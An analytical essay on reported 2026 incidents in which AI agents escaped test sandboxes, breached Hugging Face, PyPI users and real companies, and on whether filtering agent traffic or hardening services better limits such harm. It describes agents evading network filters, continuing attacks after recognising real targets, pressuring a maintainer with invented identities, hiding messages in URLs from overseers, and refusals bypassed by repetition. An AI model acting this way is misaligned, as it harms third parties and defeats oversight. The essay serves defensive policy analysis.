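The Hugging Face intrusion also shows how hard it is to recognise harmful traffic by its content or destination. The agents disguised much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the disguised data. The agents also exchanged messages with the captured machines through well-known public services, including Hugging Face's own public datasets. A filter based on the reputation of destinations would have let those messages through.

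Safety guardrails on commercial AI models, a different kind of filter, hindered the defenders. Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first asked these models to help analyse the attack, but the guardrails blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This is a real case of a harmless request that looked just like a harmful one, though it isn't an argument for removing the guardrails, since they protect against misuse of the models.

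### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Several monitoring tools picked up signs of them, but the alerts were ranked too low for anyone to see the whole attack in time.

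One of the repairs was itself a traffic filter, since Hugging Face blocked its programs from contacting the internal service that gives machines their credentials.

After failing to secure its mirror, OpenAI removed it from the research environment. High-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, though some can use a cached copy of the web. Two independent layers of network controls are meant to enforce this. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

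Either approach could have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI could have given the agents a mirror with no live connection and had a separate system copy new packages into it. Hugging Face could have fixed its dataset software, and perhaps found and cancelled the exposed logins on its site. But fixing Hugging Face alone would have left the agents online and free to try other services. Besides the program on Modal, they had already used an exposed login to store material in a customer's account at another company. A better filter would have protected all three services.

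### Anthropic's models and three organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company providing the test environment, had left the connection open.

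In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting only a fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. Mythos 5 used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. Early in its reasoning, it had correctly noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

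An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It took credentials from an exposed page meant for developers and used SQL injection. It stopped after identifying the system as real.

That scan resembles the earlier calculation in which an agent looks for one weak service among 10,000. It shows that an agent can search thousands of services in a single run and find one it can break into with basic techniques. It doesn't show what share of services are weak, because scanning a target isn't the same as attacking it thoroughly, and the model stopped after one success.

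A working block on internet access would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic thought it had one but had failed to install or test it, so the incidents are not evidence of what a filter can do. Stronger passwords and ordinary repairs might also have stopped Opus 4.7 and the research model. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

The PyPI case is harder to reconcile with the hardening premise. The registry is supposed to accept packages from new users, so the harmful upload was a valid request. PyPI's own security systems removed the package, but only after it had run on the 15 systems. The security company could have limited its losses by keeping credentials away from a program meant to install suspicious software.

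A coding agent's usual allowlist would have included PyPI but would probably still have stopped this attack, because Mythos 5 needed an outside email provider to open an account. A rule that allowed downloads and blocked uploads would have been a better safeguard, since it would also have stopped an agent that already had an account.

No outside attacker directed the models, but calling them misaligned is also questionable. Anthropic had told them to attack and had given them false information about where they were. It considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. That seems fair for the early part of each run, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

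### The AI Security Institute's open-internet runs

AISI deliberately left the agents' internet access on. According to TechSpot, it also switched off safeguards against malicious cyber activity to measure what the models could do at their best. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

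In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities and pressured a maintainer to approve the code, Scientific American reports. AISI wrote in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had lasted from 25 to 28 July.

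AISI had chosen to give the agents access, so it had no filter that could fail. An allowlist of tools and test machines would have prevented the attempts but made the exercise less realistic. Hardening services would have done little, because the target was a person and the code-hosting site was working as intended.

The unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of the runs, but that isn't a good estimate of how often agents behave this way. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers traced all 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors". One model was responsible for most of them. AISI is unsure how far that model understood that it was dealing with real people.

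### OpenAI's limits after the summer

OpenAI had another escape after it tightened its network. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever these involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, so the September escape may not have been the only reason.

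Securing the chatbot better wouldn't have prevented the query, because a public chatbot is meant to answer questions from strangers. A better filter would have stopped it, but the company had spent the summer rebuilding its filters after a much more serious escape. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against relying on filters than the Anthropic case, where nobody had checked that internet access was off.

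Filters that restrict agents to reading can also miss messages between agents. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents without any tool for communicating left messages for one another in shared systems. In an example that OpenAI calls hypothetical but highly representative, the agents put the messages in web addresses listed on a shared page.

An agent that can only fetch pages may still be able to send text by putting it in the addresses it requests. If a public site records and displays those requests, other agents can read the text. This doesn't require a flaw in the site, so hardening the site against exploits wouldn't prevent it. Restricting the agent to a fixed list of complete addresses would prevent it, but that only works for narrow jobs.

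### Two opposite lessons

Someone who favours securing services can argue that the filters failed. OpenAI had every reason to confine agents it was testing for their ability to attack computers, but they escaped more than once. Anthropic believed its tests were offline when they weren't. If the companies that build these models can't reliably keep them off the internet, other organisations probably can't either, so service operators should prepare for agents with full internet access.

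Preparing services in this way makes sense, but it doesn't justify removing the filters. In July, a service failed first. OpenAI's mirror contained flaws that neither JFrog, its maker, nor OpenAI, its operator, knew about, and those flaws caused the filter to fail. Anyone who treats this as evidence for securing services instead of filtering traffic would have to explain why other operators will do better than OpenAI and JFrog did.

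Supporters of filtering can argue that the services' own defences failed. Hugging Face had specialist staff and modern monitoring, and agents still got administrator access. Two of the organisations that Claude entered hadn't noticed. One effective limit at OpenAI or Anthropic would have protected all of these victims, along with every other service the agents might have tried. But a service's operator can't make a developer repair its sandbox, so the service still needs its own protection.

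One could also blame the way the sandboxes were built. OpenAI let many separate test runs use one login for the mirror, which helped the agents communicate, and gave the mirror a live connection. Its staff saw warning signs and let testing continue. Anthropic and Irregular didn't confirm that internet access was off. On this view, the 2026 incidents only compare poor filters with poorly secured services, and provide little evidence about how well good versions of either would work.

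This explains the Anthropic case well and much of the OpenAI one. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* similarly argues that the important bugs were in "ordinary isolation and data-processing code", and recommends that companies use AI to search their own systems for such bugs. But this explanation is a limited excuse, because organisations will continue to misconfigure things and agents can now find the mistakes quickly. A plan that works only if everyone builds carefully isn't much use for the internet as a whole, whether it relies on filtering traffic or securing services.

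Neither approach addresses why the agents attacked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the systems around them. The test also included tasks that may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck might have prevented some of the attacks without changes to the network or Hugging Face.

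### What the cases cannot show

The incidents are evidence of what agents can do, but they can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Most of these agents were in tests where they were told to break into computers, and they often lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the rate of attacks on systems outside the task by more than 99%. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked its models' behaviour. These are the companies' own claims, and their safeguards don't help against an attacker who runs an open-weight model without any.

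The incidents also can't show how often filters and services succeed. When a filter blocks a connection or a website rejects a stolen password, usually nobody publishes the result. OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attacks but gives no total. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but this is public only because the agent later got out through the mirror.

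Some successful attacks are probably missing too. Anthropic found its incidents, the earliest from April, only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The six runs are about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed, but that rate is a poor estimate of the risk from an agent with internet access, because the review covered every run where Claude could have obtained access, including runs where it didn't.

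The parties involved also control much of the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work at OpenAI's offices over six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

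A LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms for the investigation and then taking credit for independent scrutiny. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation behind the investigation, wants outsiders to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Until one takes place, the explanation of why OpenAI's agents attacked comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

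The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was in ordinary use rather than in a test, and it needed access to GitHub and a blog to do its job.

### The cases compared

In the table, a "better filter" is one that still lets the agent do its assigned work. Such a filter is easy to design for a laboratory test that needs only a few packages and some practice machines, so the filter column doesn't show how well filtering would work for agents in everyday use.

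| Case | Limit meant to hold | Weakness at a service | Harm | Would a better filter have prevented it? | Would a harder service have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | No direct internet access, with packages from an internal mirror | Flaws in the mirror and at Hugging Face, exposed logins, excessive permissions | Control of some production systems, private data and code copied | Yes | Yes, but other services would have remained exposed |
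| Claude Opus 4.7 and a company with the same name as its target | No internet access, but the connection was open | Basic security weaknesses | Credentials taken, database accessed | Yes | Probably |
| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI | No internet access, but the connection was open | Credentials within reach of a malware scanner | Malicious code run on 15 systems, one company breached | Yes | Only in part, because the upload was valid |
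| Anthropic's research model and a company's application | No internet access, but the connection was open | Exposed credentials and SQL injection | One application breached | Yes | Probably |
| AISI's 122 runs, July | None, because AISI allowed internet access | None needed | None known | Yes, with a less realistic test | No |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | A network filter | None needed | An unauthorised query to a chatbot | Yes | No |
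| Messages between OpenAI's agents in training | No communication between the agents | None needed | Agents shared information they were not meant to share | Yes, if it also fixed the addresses they could request | No |

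## Who can apply each approach, and what each leaves uncovered

A developer that filters its agents' traffic protects every service from those agents, but not from agents run by others. Leading laboratories can't solve this by building better filters, because models that are good at hacking become free to download within months of the laboratories' own. An operator that hardens a service protects it from every agent, including unfiltered ones, but does little for other services.

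### One filter for many services, one repair against many agents

Sabin reports that by early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during tests. One working filter at OpenAI would have protected all of them. Without it, each organisation needed security good enough to stop agents it had no reason to expect.

A developer needs to restrict more than the agents that take hacking tests, because agents doing other tasks can also start looking for security flaws. One agent searching for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for flaws as another way to get them.

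Hardening also works against agents built for attack, which Nichols and colleagues treat as a separate problem from protecting ordinary agents against takeover. Someone who builds an attack agent won't install a filter to stop it, but repairing a flaw in a service prevents both the agent and human intruders from using that flaw.

Developers can filter only the traffic of agents they run on their own machines, whether in tests or in hosted products. If a customer runs the agent and calls the model over the internet, the customer's network determines where the agent's requests can go. The developer can still monitor what passes through the model, refuse a dangerous task or close the account. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses these controls too.

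### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by how long ago the best closed models performed equally well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI's estimate of four to seven months combines two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test a particular skill, and almost seven months behind on long attacks through simulated networks. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's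 centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Suppose every leading laboratory filtered its agents perfectly from today. If downloadable models stayed seven months behind the best ones, then seven months from now anyone could download a model that hacks as well as today's best and run it without a filter. The developer couldn't recall the copies already on private machines. Safety training would offer little protection, because people who have the weights can often undo it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

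The lag may change, and a sudden advance at a closed laboratory would lengthen it for a while. A longer lag would give operators more time to repair their services, but any service left unrepaired would still eventually face unfiltered agents.

### What 80% and 70% coverage add up to

Suppose, as an invented example, that agents make 1,000 harmful attempts, spread evenly across agents and services. If filters cover 80% of the agents and stop 90% of those agents' harmful attempts, filtering alone stops 720 attempts and leaves 280 (28%). If hardening covers 70% of the services and defeats 90% of the attempts against them, hardening alone stops 630 and leaves 370 (37%).

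If the two defences work independently, the share that gets past both is 0.28 × 0.37, or about 10%.

| | Hardened service | Unhardened service |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered agent | 560 attempts, about 6 succeed | 240 attempts, 24 succeed |
| Unfiltered agent | 140 attempts, 14 succeed | 60 attempts, all 60 succeed |

Of the 104 successes, 60 come from unfiltered agents attacking unhardened services, so they would remain even if both defences worked perfectly wherever they already exist. Extending the same imperfect hardening from 70% to 90% of services would help slightly more, leaving about 53 successes in total.

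The 10% figure depends partly on the assumption that the defences fail independently, which is probably too favourable. A valid but harmful request, such as a fraudulent payment from a genuine account, may be hard for both the filter and the service to detect, so a request that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

The other assumption is that agents choose their targets at random. If every agent targeted unhardened services, hardening the other 70% would prevent nothing, and 280 attempts would succeed, as with filters alone. If half the attempts deliberately targeted unhardened services and the rest were random, about 192 would succeed. An agent doesn't need to know in advance which services are weak, because it can try one after another. An unfiltered agent that picks services at random has a 37% chance of success per attempt, and a 90% chance of at least one success in five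 independent attempts.

People can also choose which agent to use, and someone planning an attack will choose one without a filter. The unfiltered 20% of agents might therefore make, say, 60% of the harmful attempts. Filters would then stop only 360 of the 1,000 attempts, and about 237 would get past both defences.

Hardening works better against an agent whose target is available from only one service. An agent seeking a particular bank's customer records can't get them from a poorly secured flower shop, although it might use the shop's server to attack the bank. Operators with the most to lose also tend to secure their services first, so the hardened 70% may hold much more than 70% of what is worth protecting.

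### Who gains and who pays

A developer that gives its agents open access gets most of the benefit, while outsiders bear much of the risk. Suppose open access speeds up a test programme, saving the developer time worth $2 million, but the expected damage is $500,000 to the developer and $5 million to other organisations. A developer that counts only its own costs will go ahead because it expects to gain $1.5 million, even though the expected net loss to everyone combined is $3.5 million.

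Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions in a September 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The group alluded to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to give cyber defence immediate priority. The letter's advice is still good, but a developer that recommends hardening is also recommending that other people pay for safety from its agents.

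Service owners have a similar incentive to neglect security. If it costs $3,000 to secure a small website and a break-in would cost its owner an expected $500, the owner will probably leave it as it is. This calculation leaves out the $10,000 that others might lose if an intruder uses the site to attack them.

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) distinguishes systems whose security depends on everyone's total effort, on the least careful party or on the most careful one. Where the least careful party decides the outcome, nobody gains by doing more than that party, so security settles at the level chosen by whoever benefits least from it relative to the cost. Adding parties to such a system makes it less reliable. Where one party's effort is enough, the party with the most to gain does the work and everyone else relies on it.

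An agent that needs only a foothold somewhere can get in through the least carefully secured service, so hardening depends on every operator. But when thousands of services share a library, one organisation can find and fix a flaw for all of them, provided the others install the fix. Outside help is therefore most valuable for shared code. It is least able to replace an operator's own work on problems such as leaked passwords and excessive permissions.

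Filtering also depends on the least careful party, since one laboratory that doesn't filter its agents' traffic can release a dangerous agent onto the internet. At first only a few parties need to filter, and a government could inspect them all. Each open-weight release adds everyone who downloads the model to that group.

### Liability, audits and rules for software

Liability would make a developer count the $5 million in the example as its own cost. According to Lotz, a 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the unauthorised access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", which will be hard to show if the staff thought the agents were offline. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*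 that courts haven't fully tested how existing laws apply to AI, and that intent and knowledge are especially difficult to prove. According to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The nuisance claim comes close to the economic argument. The state says unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claim yet. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face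 hack* reports.

The fines alone would hardly change a large developer's decisions, and a court order on how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, and had disclosed only 27 publicly. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would be $400,000 in total. The court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct.

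The gap between 80 and 27 is also a reason liability may need outside audits. Victims can't sue over an intrusion they never hear about, and developers have little reason to publicise every failure. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models. It reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An audit of an open-weight developer couldn't establish how strangers will run the model, though an audit of a closed laboratory can check its filters.

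Rules that require secure software help protect the services agents reach. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to ship them without known exploitable flaws and to supply security updates, usually for at least five years. These duties are due to apply from December 2027. The cost falls on companies that can fix a flaw once for all their customers. The act mostly leaves out ordinary websites and free software written by volunteers, which include some of the weakest services, and it doesn't require customers to install updates.

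Varian's analysis suggests placing responsibility on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. That is clearly the developer in the case of a laboratory test, and it is the manufacturer when a widely used router has a flaw. When an anonymous person runs an open-weight agent, there may be nobody to sue, and only the service operators can do much to reduce the risk.

### Filters now, repairs later

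A deployer can shorten an allowlist in minutes, and OpenAI announced tighter limits on internet access within weeks of discovering the Hugging Face attack. But a filter added quickly may not work, as a later escape at OpenAI showed. A deployer can also remove a filter just as quickly if a competitor's unrestricted agent starts winning customers, whereas a repaired flaw in a service normally stays repaired.

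Repairs take longer partly for good reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a patch to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. A hospital, for example, can't restart the computers in an operating theatre whenever an update arrives.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude Mythos Preview recent security patches and asking it to develop attacks on systems that hadn't installed them. From 18 Firefox patches, the model built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built eight that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. Axios reports that the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours to build.

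The June result came from a closed model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had done something similar with Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The tests differed, so the time between them doesn't measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The tests do show that an operator who waits to install a patch can no longer count on attackers needing scarce expertise.

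The timing is worst for organisations that patch slowly. Health-care organisations take an average of 491 days to patch, more than twice the seven-month lag, so many of the flaws they know about today could still be unfixed when models as capable as today's best are free to download.

### Put the best AI on defence, or restrict agents first?

Schneier, a security specialist, concludes that defenders need the strongest models as soon as possible. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a Foreign Policy article he republished in August 2026, he calls attempts to control AI "futile", including restricted access to models, export controls, kill switches and pauses in research. Most of these apply in only one country, and most don't affect a model someone runs on their own machine. He argues that because open models are only months behind, restrictions mainly hold back defenders,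 and he cites Hugging Face's trouble getting help from American models during the attack. He also expects newer models to attack software that older models wrote, so defenders will keep needing the newest ones.

Schneier may be right that the measured lag overstates the closed laboratories' lead. He says that smaller open models can equal the leading ones if they have a more sophisticated harness, and that the Czech company Aisle used this approach to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

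But "futile" is too strong. A control that doesn't cover every agent can still prevent harm from those it covers, as the filters on 80% of agents do in the example. Schneier's list also omits limits on where a developer's own agents may send requests. Such limits would have prevented the attack he describes, and they don't depend on what a stranger does with an open model.

The argument for restricting agents first is that defenders change slowly. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that defences which stop one attack can protect against millions of others. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, The Next Web reports. Delangue's claim is plausible for organisations that can install such defences quickly, but the hospital in Papadatos's example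 would struggle to do so.

A coalition of state attorneys general has asked for such a restriction. It wants OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the breach until the company can show that it can run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could meet that condition on its own. A rule restricting agents until services catch up would be much harder to end, because it would depend on millions of operators, some of whom own equipment that will never get another update. Each new model would also find flaws that the last one missed. A more workable rule would lift restrictions for particular uses, such as shopping, once the services involved can check what an agent's owner has approved.

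The two approaches conflict less when access to models is distinguished from the models' access to the internet. A company can give a model its source code and have it search for flaws on an isolated machine, so a developer can use its best AI for defence while keeping agents' traffic restricted. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible later stage in which organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. They could do most of that work offline too, though they might break the vendor's product by patching it.

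The remaining disagreement is over which defenders get the strongest models before attackers do. Open models take a few months to catch up with the best closed ones, and only defenders with access to those closed models benefit from that time.
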